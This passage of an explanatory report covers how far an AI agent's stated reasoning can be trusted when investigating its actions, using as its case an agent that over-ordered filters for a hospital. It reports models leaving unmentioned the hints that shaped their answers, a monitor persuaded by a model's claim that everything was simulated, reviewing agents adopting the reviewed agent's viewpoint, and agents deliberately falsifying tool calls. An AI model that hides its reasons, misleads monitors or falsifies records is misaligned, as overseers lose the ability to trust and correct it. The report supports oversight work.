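Controlled experiments have found similar gaps. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models chose "(A)" more often for new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern when they explained their answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

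These are old models, and a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a purchase. A model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasons, but it may need written steps to work through a long problem, so reasoning text may be more informative about a complicated order than about a simple one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed even when the reasoning is read, and that the value of reading it may be fragile.

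OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives two reasons why stated reasoning may become less useful. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and later training can give models more control over what they write. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their actions. The note could therefore have been a cause even if the broker's agent never mentioned it.

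### Weighing reasoning against actions

An agent's stated reasoning can persuade reviewers to accept its view of events. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an AI monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the reasoning was left out, but only about 1% when it was included, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. METR had a similar problem with the AI agents that helped it read roughly 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and some made errors that METR did not notice for some time.

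Reviewers who ignore the reasoning can also miss harm. In the internal research model's case, the actions alone did not look suspicious, and the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. It therefore makes sense to have one reviewer read only the actions and another read everything, then examine the points where they disagree.

Records of actions need checking too. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although all those it found were small tests and easy to spot. The supplier's copy of the filter order is better evidence of what the broker's agent ordered than the agent's own transcript.

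The table shows how an investigator might treat different passages in the reasoning of the broker's agent.

| What the agent wrote before ordering | What it supports | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplier counts in boxes, so I need 1,200 boxes" | The agent used the note | Re-run it without the note |
| Nothing about boxes or the note | Very little | Re-run it without the note |
| "The hospital probably wants several years' stock" | The agent considered the size of the order, but this may be an excuse and not the reason | State in the request that the filters are for one month, and re-run it |
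| "This is 100 times what the hospital asked for" | The agent had noticed the mismatch | Find the request and the box size in its input |

The last passage would matter most to the hospital. It would be strong evidence that the agent had the information it needed to avoid the mistake, even if nobody could establish why it went ahead. The broker could then no longer argue that its agent couldn't have known how many filters were in a box.

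If the agent wrote the first passage, its explanation would agree with the 40 re-runs. The explanation comes from the actual run but may not give the real reason, while the re-runs test the note's effect but only in other runs. Together they would make a good case that the note led to the order. If the agent gave some other reason, the re-runs should carry more weight than its explanation.
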